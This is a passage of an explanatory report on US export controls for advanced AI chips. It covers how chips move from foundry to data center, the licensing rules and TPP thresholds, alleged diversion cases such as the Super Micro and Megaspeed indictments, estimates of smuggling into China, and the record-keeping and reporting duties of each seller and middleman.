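# Safeguards for Sellers of AI Chips: Hardware Identity, Custody Records, Suspicious-Order Reporting and Export-Control Compliance

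## How AI chips are sold and which sales are controlled

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China and a number of other countries. Private firms do much of the work of applying these restrictions, since they have to decide whether an order can go ahead. Some chips are diverted anyway, meaning that they are moved to a place, user or use that their export rules or license do not allow. Sellers can guard against diversion by checking their customers, proving a chip's identity, recording who holds it, verifying where it is and reporting suspicious orders. How much these safeguards can achieve depends on who handles a chip between the factory and the data center, and on which handovers US law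 covers.

### From designer to data center

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, and the designers often do not sell directly to end users. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says these two features of the trade make smuggling easier. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

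Nvidia designed the H100, an accelerator released in 2022, but owns no factory that could make it. It orders the chip from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, and then a packager, which may be TSMC itself or a contractor, mounts each finished processor beside its memory. Nvidia buys the result, so the foundry and packager know the designer but usually nobody further down the chain. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90 percent as of 2023. A foundry can also be wrong about its own customer. The same paper repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front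 companies.

A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro then buys the H100, usually on a board with seven others, and builds a server around the board. How much Nvidia knows about the final user at this point depends largely on the size of the order. A big cloud company normally negotiates its supply directly with Nvidia, even if a server maker handles the invoice. When a start-up orders a few dozen servers, Nvidia may see only the server maker's name.

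Server makers sell directly to their largest customers and reach many others through distributors, which are wholesalers that buy in bulk, hold stock and extend credit. Distributors sell the servers to resellers, who install and support them for the final buyer. The reseller is often the only firm in the chain that has met that buyer. A broker may bring two of these parties together for a commission without owning or handling the goods, and may know a buyer the seller does not know.

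Between sales, a freight forwarder books the ship or aircraft and prepares the customs papers. The forwarder takes custody of the chip but never owns it, and its information comes from an invoice, a packing list and a delivery address.

The chip ends up in a data center, whose operator may own the servers or may only rent floor space and electricity to a tenant who owns them. In both cases, other people can use the chip by renting its computing power over the internet, and the company they rent from may be the only one that knows who they are. Contracts differ on when ownership passes, and a used chip can be resold several times.

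### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods that also have military uses. The Act covers three kinds of movement:

- An export sends an item out of the United States.
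- A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer passes it to a new user, or puts it to a new use, within one foreign country.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan ships a server containing an H100 to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller sells it to a data center in Malaysia, which sells it a year later to another company in the same city. US law treats both border crossings as reexports and the last sale as an in-country transfer, even though the server was never in the United States and the later sellers are not American. Each of the three transactions needs a license wherever the EAR require one, just as an export from California would.

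The foreign direct product rule brings the Taiwanese chip under American law. An item made abroad falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology. Leading foundries depend on American machines for many production steps, so their advanced chips meet this test. For AI chips, the rule applies regardless of destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept this worldwide scope when it revised the controls in November 2026.

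Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS assigns classification number 3A090 to advanced AI chips and 4A090 to computers that contain them. It also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. If a sale needs a license, BIS may review the application case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means it will normally refuse.

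The Entity List is a public list of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may send the items specified in their listing without a license. Because the restrictions apply by name, a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports tighter controls, said in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

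### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a designer from changing the result just by quoting a different precision. The formal definition counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them. This gives the same answer because published specifications already count each step as two operations.

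The most powerful version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives roughly the same TPP (1,979 × 8). This is more than three times the threshold of 4,800 in 3A090.a, the stricter of the two tiers for processors. Nvidia also advertises speeds about twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the EAR don't count those speeds.

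A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its TPP per square millimeter is at least 5.92. Without that second test, a designer could avoid the control by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker data-center chips.

TPP does not measure memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a finished model rather than training a new one. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of just under 2,400, which is too low for either tier. Feith notes that its fast memory nevertheless makes it useful for running AI at large scale.

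### What may be sold to whom

The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), began to take effect on October 7, 2022. It covered only chips whose performance reached 4,800 and whose links to other chips reached a set speed. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions with slower links, and sold them in China. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control. From November 17, 2023, sellers also needed a license for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was located.

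In January 2025, days before the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

This unexpectedly left some sellers unsure whether sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore still needed a license, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement on company headquarters for the most powerful chips. Feith told senators that Chinese companies had apparently been getting advanced chips through this gap for months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not accept that the law had a gap. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced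 Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that the requirement had stayed in force, though the agency took a year to clarify this.

Policy on sales to China itself changed repeatedly. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the much stronger H200 in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the seller meets conditions on supply, customer screening and testing. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit at about 20,900, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at about 36,000.

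The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipping H200s directly from Taiwan to China would be a reexport, which BIS still reviews with a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States first. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this also lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. Feith says China had not received any H200s as of April 2026, and thinks the Chinese government's resistance may be as much the cause as American strictness.

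The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The new rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply computing power to such companies on a large scale. It also adds five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Following an executive order, the rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI.

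As of December 2026, the position for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, is as follows. License exceptions cover some sales.

| Who receives the chips | What the seller needs |
|---|---|
| A buyer in China or Macau | A license. BIS reviews exports of the H200 and weaker chips from the United States case by case, and presumes denial for everything else. |
| A company elsewhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | A license, with a presumption of denial |
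| A buyer in another country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which take in much of the Middle East and Central Asia | In general, a license |
| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A license, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files reports |
| A data center anywhere that provides computing power above 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | A license, which BIS reviews case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. |
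| A buyer in most other countries, such as Germany or Japan | No license on account of the country alone. The rules on headquarters, data centers and the Entity List still apply. |

The data-center threshold equals about 760 H100s, and sites that operate as one network count together. The threshold also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center in Malaysia starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use, even if the original sale was lawful. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to get a license.

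### The purpose of the controls and the case against them

BIS justifies the controls on the grounds that large numbers of advanced chips can train and run models that could help a rival state develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. Supporters add that the United States has its clearest lead in computing power. Feith testified that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

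Critics reply that the controls delay China without stopping it, and that they have drawbacks. CSIS points to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that built competitive models using chips bought before the ban and smuggled chips. It also argues that restrictions give Beijing a reason to finance its own chipmakers, and that tracking requirements would push other countries toward suppliers that impose fewer conditions. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without any comparable American controls, so its drive for self-reliance does not depend on them. Tang and Tran find that the offer of H200s has not slowed that drive either. The DeepSeek example can also support the controls, since a laboratory that relies on smuggled chips evidently had trouble finding equally good ones at home.

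## How chips are diverted, and how many

Most of the chips that reach China illegally seem to travel as ordinary freight. In the cases American prosecutors have brought, someone buys the chips in the name of a company that appears entitled to have them, then ships them to China through a third country. The motive is the resale price, which may be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so dealers there can advertise them openly.

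Much of what the public knows about individual schemes comes from indictments, and the people named in them are presumed innocent unless they plead guilty or are convicted. Two of the cases below have produced guilty pleas, but the remaining claims are still allegations.

### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men tied to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The charges refer to the company only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro confirmed the connection in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it is not a defendant.

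*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Department of Justice press release from the same month, describes the scheme. The buyer on paper was a firm in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order, and the firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China, though nobody involved had a license to send them there.

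Before the November 2026 rule, an order from a firm in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could go ahead without BIS review, which made buyers there useful for diverting chips.

The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors allege that most of these purchases ended up in China, but they give a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The full amount would correspond to about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them B200s.

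Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. Other false records named Company-1 as the end user.

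Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China when Super Micro's auditors came to inspect them in August 2025. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, and showed those to the auditors instead. Some of the same replicas were allegedly in place for a check the Commerce Department arranged that December. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them beforehand, including by moving labels and serial-number stickers.

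This kind of deception was already public knowledge. Gregory Allen's 2025 written testimony to the House science committee cited a December 2024 report in The Information about smugglers who copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. An auditor who visited Company-1 eight months after that report therefore had reason to check more than the serial number labels.

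Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters, 2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea establishes only his own guilt. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang is still at large.

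Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the accused deceived the company too. Its independent directors have opened an investigation, which also covers its export compliance program. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia faced charges as of December 9, according to *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026).

### Shell companies and false labels

Smaller schemes have operated without an insider at the server maker. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares the Super Micro case with three others in which American companies bought or shipped the hardware.

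Hao Global was a company in Missouri City, Texas, run by Alan Hao Hsu. It bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad under labels such as "adapter modules". The US attorney for the district, Nicholas Ganjei, said Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Prosecutors value the chips that Hsu exported or tried to export at $160 million.

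The evidence in this case is stronger than in most because it led to a plea deal. Based on that deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Other cases in its list imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, which would make those chips worth about $45 million, so the headline figure of $160 million is a poor guide to how much China received.

In November 2025, prosecutors brought a case involving Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, with the name of a real-estate business. According to Dennis, its operators, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, through Malaysia and Thailand. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, said the group falsified paperwork and created fake contracts. Agents stopped a second shipment, of 50 H200s.

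The most recent of the three cases dates from October 1, 2026, and concerns Earthmade Computer, a California reseller owned by Greg Lui. Prosecutors allege that the company sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. They value the servers at $300 million and have traced $176 million in wire payments.

Smugglers who have spoken to journalists describe much the same methods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on reports by six news outlets. Most of the Chinese sellers in those reports said they used overseas shell companies and several distributors, and some shipments were disguised as tea or toys. One broker handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. According to a press account quoted by Epoch AI, the order was large enough to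 trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch still counts the chips as smuggled.

### Megaspeed

The largest unresolved question concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. A cloud company is a more convincing customer than a real-estate firm because it has a genuine reason to buy thousands of chips and keep them in several countries.

Between its founding and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI relies on. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for, most of them apparently from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Some of the equipment could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that the count missed, so the gap does not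 prove diversion. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China.

Prosecutors brought Megaspeed into the Super Micro case on December 8, 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that adds a third defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The department says one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts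 the number of servers at more than 1,000. Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed itself is not a defendant.

In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed got its hardware directly from Nvidia and from the server maker Aivres, and that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different firms. If prosecutors are right about Shao, Megaspeed also obtained Super Micro servers that other companies had ordered in their own names. A customer check that counted only the equipment Megaspeed officially owned would have missed those servers.

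Nvidia may also have had a conflict of interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and whom officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Compliance staff may go easier on a customer whose head is close to their own chief executive, or may never learn of the relationship. It is not known whether this affected Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said he had not believed that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information.

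### Nvidia's change of position

The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That May, while Nvidia was seeking permission to sell more chips to China, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the systems were too big to smuggle, since one of Nvidia's latest weighed nearly two tons, but size is little obstacle to someone who ships servers by commercial freight.

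After the first Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licenses. Their letter, described in Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026), also cites Huang's assurance that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully".

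Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and he stressed how complicated the supply chain is (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). In his written statement, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the industry and government had to work together. He announced new posts for a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence, a board committee on export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

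Huang said he believes that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting them. Even if that is true, Nvidia may have sold chips to customers who were diverting them without its knowledge or buying them for somebody else. Nvidia says that it is still investigating Megaspeed and will cooperate with the government. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demands that Nvidia preserve all its records, and Warren accuses Huang of having lied repeatedly to justify sales to China.

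### How many chips reach China

Researchers have tried to estimate the total number of diverted chips, either by extrapolating from known cases or by measuring the market for smuggled chips inside China.

Epoch AI estimates that the allegations in indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips. Because newer chips are more powerful, Epoch also converts the total into H100-equivalents, counting each B200 as more than two H100s. The converted total is about 282,000, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly nine-tenths of it. The best-known total therefore depends heavily on two cases that no court has yet decided.

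Known cases can set only a minimum for the total, because they leave out undiscovered schemes and any investigations that are still secret. Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, compares smuggling to an iceberg in his interview with Tavenner, saying that to estimate its size, one has to know whether 50 percent or 90 percent is under water. Even the minimum holds only if the chips counted really arrived. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its sum of allegations neither a floor nor a ceiling, although it thinks the true total is almost certainly higher.

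To get from the known cases to a total, Epoch AI makes two corrections. In simplified form:

Total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Using the middle of Epoch's ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed, and its 80 percent allowance for the accuracy of reports, reduces the 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 150,000. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives a total of 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 if 80 percent came to light, and 1.5 million if 10 percent did. Epoch's own calculation repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

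The result depends heavily on the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where roughly 25 and 33 percent of cases, respectively, are detected. It argues that investigators should detect a larger share of smuggled chips than of smuggled drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

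The second method avoids this problem but has others. It multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers, most of which sold between 204 and 12,000 chips each. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

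Epoch AI combines the two methods into a final estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The median number of actual chips is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. This is probably the source of the widely quoted figure of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner also gives.

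The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had earlier estimated that a median of about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers, as Hao Global and Janford did. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk from server makers or chip designers, and send part of the hardware to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

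Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS and both rely on many of the same press reports. The evidence supports a total of at least tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year, and probably hundreds of thousands. It can't show whether smuggling is a minor source of China's computing power or the main one. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

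### The warning signs

Many of these schemes left signs that someone in the supply chain could have noticed, though the signs are easier to see in hindsight. A new cloud company in Malaysia that orders thousands of chips may be honest, and a route through Kuala Lumpur proves little because the region has many genuine data centers. The signs were also scattered among firms that each knew only part of the deal. A bank, for example, could see where the money came from but not what was shipped.

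The table lists the main stages of each scheme and the warning sign visible at the time. The entries for Super Micro, Janford, Earthmade and Megaspeed rest largely on allegations.

| Scheme and stage | Warning sign at the time | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Company-1 places ever larger orders | It was buying more servers than it had room to run | The server maker's compliance team, which did put shipments on hold |
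| Super Micro: Company-1 presents leases as proof of space | The landlord or data-center operator could not have confirmed them | The compliance team, by asking the operator directly |
| Super Micro: managers get the holds lifted and pick the auditor | People responsible for sales were influencing the check on those sales | The server maker's senior compliance staff and board |
| Super Micro: servers leave for China | The customer wanted new servers repacked in unmarked boxes | The logistics company |
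| Super Micro: auditors and officials inspect | Expensive servers sat in a warehouse instead of running, and the press had already reported copied serial numbers | The auditor and the Commerce Department's inspectors |
| Hao Global: the company orders chips | A firm with almost no assets was buying chips worth millions of dollars | The supplier in North Carolina |
| Hao Global: the chips leave the country | The labels did not match what the supplier had sold | The freight forwarder, if it compared the supplier's invoice with the export papers |
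| Janford: the company orders and pays | A business with a real-estate name was buying AI chips with money from China | The supplier, for the name, and the bank, for the payments |
| Earthmade: servers go to Kuala Lumpur | A reseller was sending very large quantities along a route that smugglers had used before, which is a weak sign by itself | The freight forwarder and the reseller's suppliers |
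| Megaspeed: imports outgrow its data centers | Nvidia's count came to about 50,000 chips fewer than the company had imported | Nvidia |
| Megaspeed: Shao's companies order servers | One of the buyer's other businesses made parts for Chinese missile and radar systems | The server maker's compliance team, by looking into who owned the buyer |
| Megaspeed: Nvidia vets the customer | Nvidia's chief executive had an undisclosed tie to the customer's head | Huang himself, and Nvidia's board and compliance team if he had told them |

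## What the law requires of each seller and middleman

Firms don't need permission to start trading AI chips. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) regulate transactions, so a firm's obligations depend mostly on what it does with a chip and what it knows, rather than on what kind of business it is. The main exception is foundries and packagers, which have had their own rule since January 2025.

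### What counts as knowledge

General Prohibition Ten reaches more people than any other provision. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport, forward "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation involving the item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. No license exception applies. A similar clause in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also covers people who only "conduct negotiations" for such deals. The prohibition still applies to a chip after the original violation, so a technician who repairs a server knowing that someone smuggled it violates the EAR too.

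A person can have knowledge without being certain. The EAR definition, which BIS quoted in a 2004 proposal to change it, says that knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning more, which lawyers call willful blindness. The 2004 proposal would have introduced a "reasonable person" standard, which is closer to ordinary carelessness. The older wording, which NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) calls the "high probability" standard, still applies.

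Suppose a reseller in Singapore gets an order for 200 servers from a company whose only address is a rented mailbox. If he avoids asking where the servers will run because the answer might lose him the sale, BIS can treat him as having knowledge. If he asks, confirms the lease with the data center and is still deceived, he probably lacks knowledge. If he never noticed the mailbox, the result is less clear and would depend on what else he had seen. BIS advises firms to start by looking for abnormal circumstances in a transaction.

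For a long time BIS rarely used the wider part of the definition. NYU describes a recent settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, and calls this an escalation. An earlier $5.8 million settlement and BIS guidance from 2024 and 2025 had already suggested this change.

Some violations require no knowledge. A server maker that sends H100s to Shanghai without a license has violated the EAR even if a clerk entered the wrong classification number by mistake. BIS can impose a civil penalty for that, but a criminal conviction requires willful conduct. Other rules apply only to someone who acts knowingly. These include General Prohibition Five, which covers forbidden end users and end uses, and the November 2026 rule on data centers.

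This distinction matters most when the buyer lies. Selling servers to a German company for use in Germany generally requires no license. If the company secretly sends them on to China, it breaks the law, but a seller who didn't know of the plan normally does not. The law therefore gives sellers a reason not to ignore obvious warning signs, but less reason to investigate a customer whose papers look fine.

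### Duties by role

A chip designer such as Nvidia must classify the chips it exports and get any required license. If it sells them to a server maker that may lawfully receive them, no general rule requires it to find out who will eventually run them. If it later learns that a customer diverted particular chips, General Prohibition Ten bars it from repairing or otherwise servicing them.

The server maker has to ask the same questions about finished systems, which it often ships from abroad. For every export or reexport, it must determine whether the item, destination, recipient or use requires a license. It must check again when the facts change, for example if a Chinese company buys a customer that was previously acceptable.

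Distributors and resellers have the same duties whenever they send chips across a border or pass them to a new user in a foreign country. A sale inside the United States, however, is not an export, so the North Carolina supplier that sold chips to Hao Global, the Texas shell company, needed no license for the sale. It would have violated the EAR only if it knew, in the wide sense, that Hao Global meant to export them illegally. A smuggler who sets up a company in Texas or Florida can therefore avoid a license review at the point of sale.

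A broker who never owns or ships the chips usually doesn't have to apply for a license. The clause on negotiations covers brokers who know of a violation, and so do the bans on conspiracy and on causing or aiding a violation. A broker who introduces a buyer to a seller and asks no further questions has few positive duties under the EAR.

The freight forwarder's position depends on who arranged the shipment. According to BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, the exporter is normally the "U.S. principal party in interest", which in most sales means the American seller. In a routed export, however, the foreign buyer arranges the transport through an agent in the United States, and responsibility for the license can shift:

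1. The foreign buyer states in writing that it accepts responsibility for determining whether the shipment needs a license and for obtaining one. One document can cover many shipments.
2. The buyer gives its American forwarder a power of attorney or other written authorization.
3. The forwarder becomes the exporter for the purposes of the EAR.
4. On request, the seller gives the buyer and forwarder the classification number or enough technical detail to work it out. It must also pass on anything it knows that will affect the license decision.

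This arrangement can leave the decision to a company that has seen little more than an invoice and a delivery address. Signing it does not exempt the seller or the forwarder from the general prohibitions. BIS can also bar a forwarder from representing clients before the agency.

Data-center operators once had little to do with export licensing after their servers arrived. The November 2026 rule on serving Chinese companies changed this, and according to Morrison Foerster, it applies even if the operator took no part in the original sale. An operator that only rents out floor space can also come under General Prohibition Ten, which covers storage, if it knows that a tenant's servers are there illegally. But an operator that moves its own servers between its buildings in the same country, for the same use, generally doesn't need a license or have to notify anyone.

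### What firms must record, and what they need not report

BIS's *Records to be retained* requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda and financial records, among other things. BIS's *Period of retention* requires them to keep these records for five years from whichever comes last: the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction. The Census Bureau's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* separately requires all parties to an export from the United States, including agents and carriers, to keep shipping documents for five years from the export date.

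Neither rule gives investigators a history of each chip. The EAR specifically require records of the serial number, make and model of exported firearms, but have no such requirement for AI chips. A server maker must keep its invoices, but the record-keeping rule does not require it to put serial numbers on them. A reseller that exports a server in 2026 and hears nothing more about it may discard the file in 2031, even if the server is still running.

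Under BIS's *EAR Part 762*, a company that turns down a preliminary inquiry must keep a record of it if a reasonably prudent exporter would believe that the proposed deal was likely to lead to a violation. Other rejected inquiries generally do not count as negotiations, so the company need not keep records of them. A distributor that rejects a suspicious order for 500 H200s should therefore keep the emails, but it does not have to tell BIS, and the buyer can immediately try another distributor.

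Reporting other people's violations is voluntary. Under the EAR, a person who learns of a past or likely violation "may notify" BIS, and failing to do so is not punishable as a breach of a reporting requirement. The closest duty is to correct earlier statements. A company that told the government who would receive a shipment must notify BIS in writing as soon as it has information that would lead a prudent person to know that a material fact has changed or may change. This duty does not cover someone who made no statement, such as a distributor that refused the order.

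Some specific rules require companies to file reports. One applies to license-free sales to American-owned recipients in Malaysia and the other four countries added in November 2026, and another covers foundries.

### The foundry rule

In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die (the bare piece of silicon before packaging) inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC was not allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei, but it had taken orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says in an August 2026 letter that Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei.

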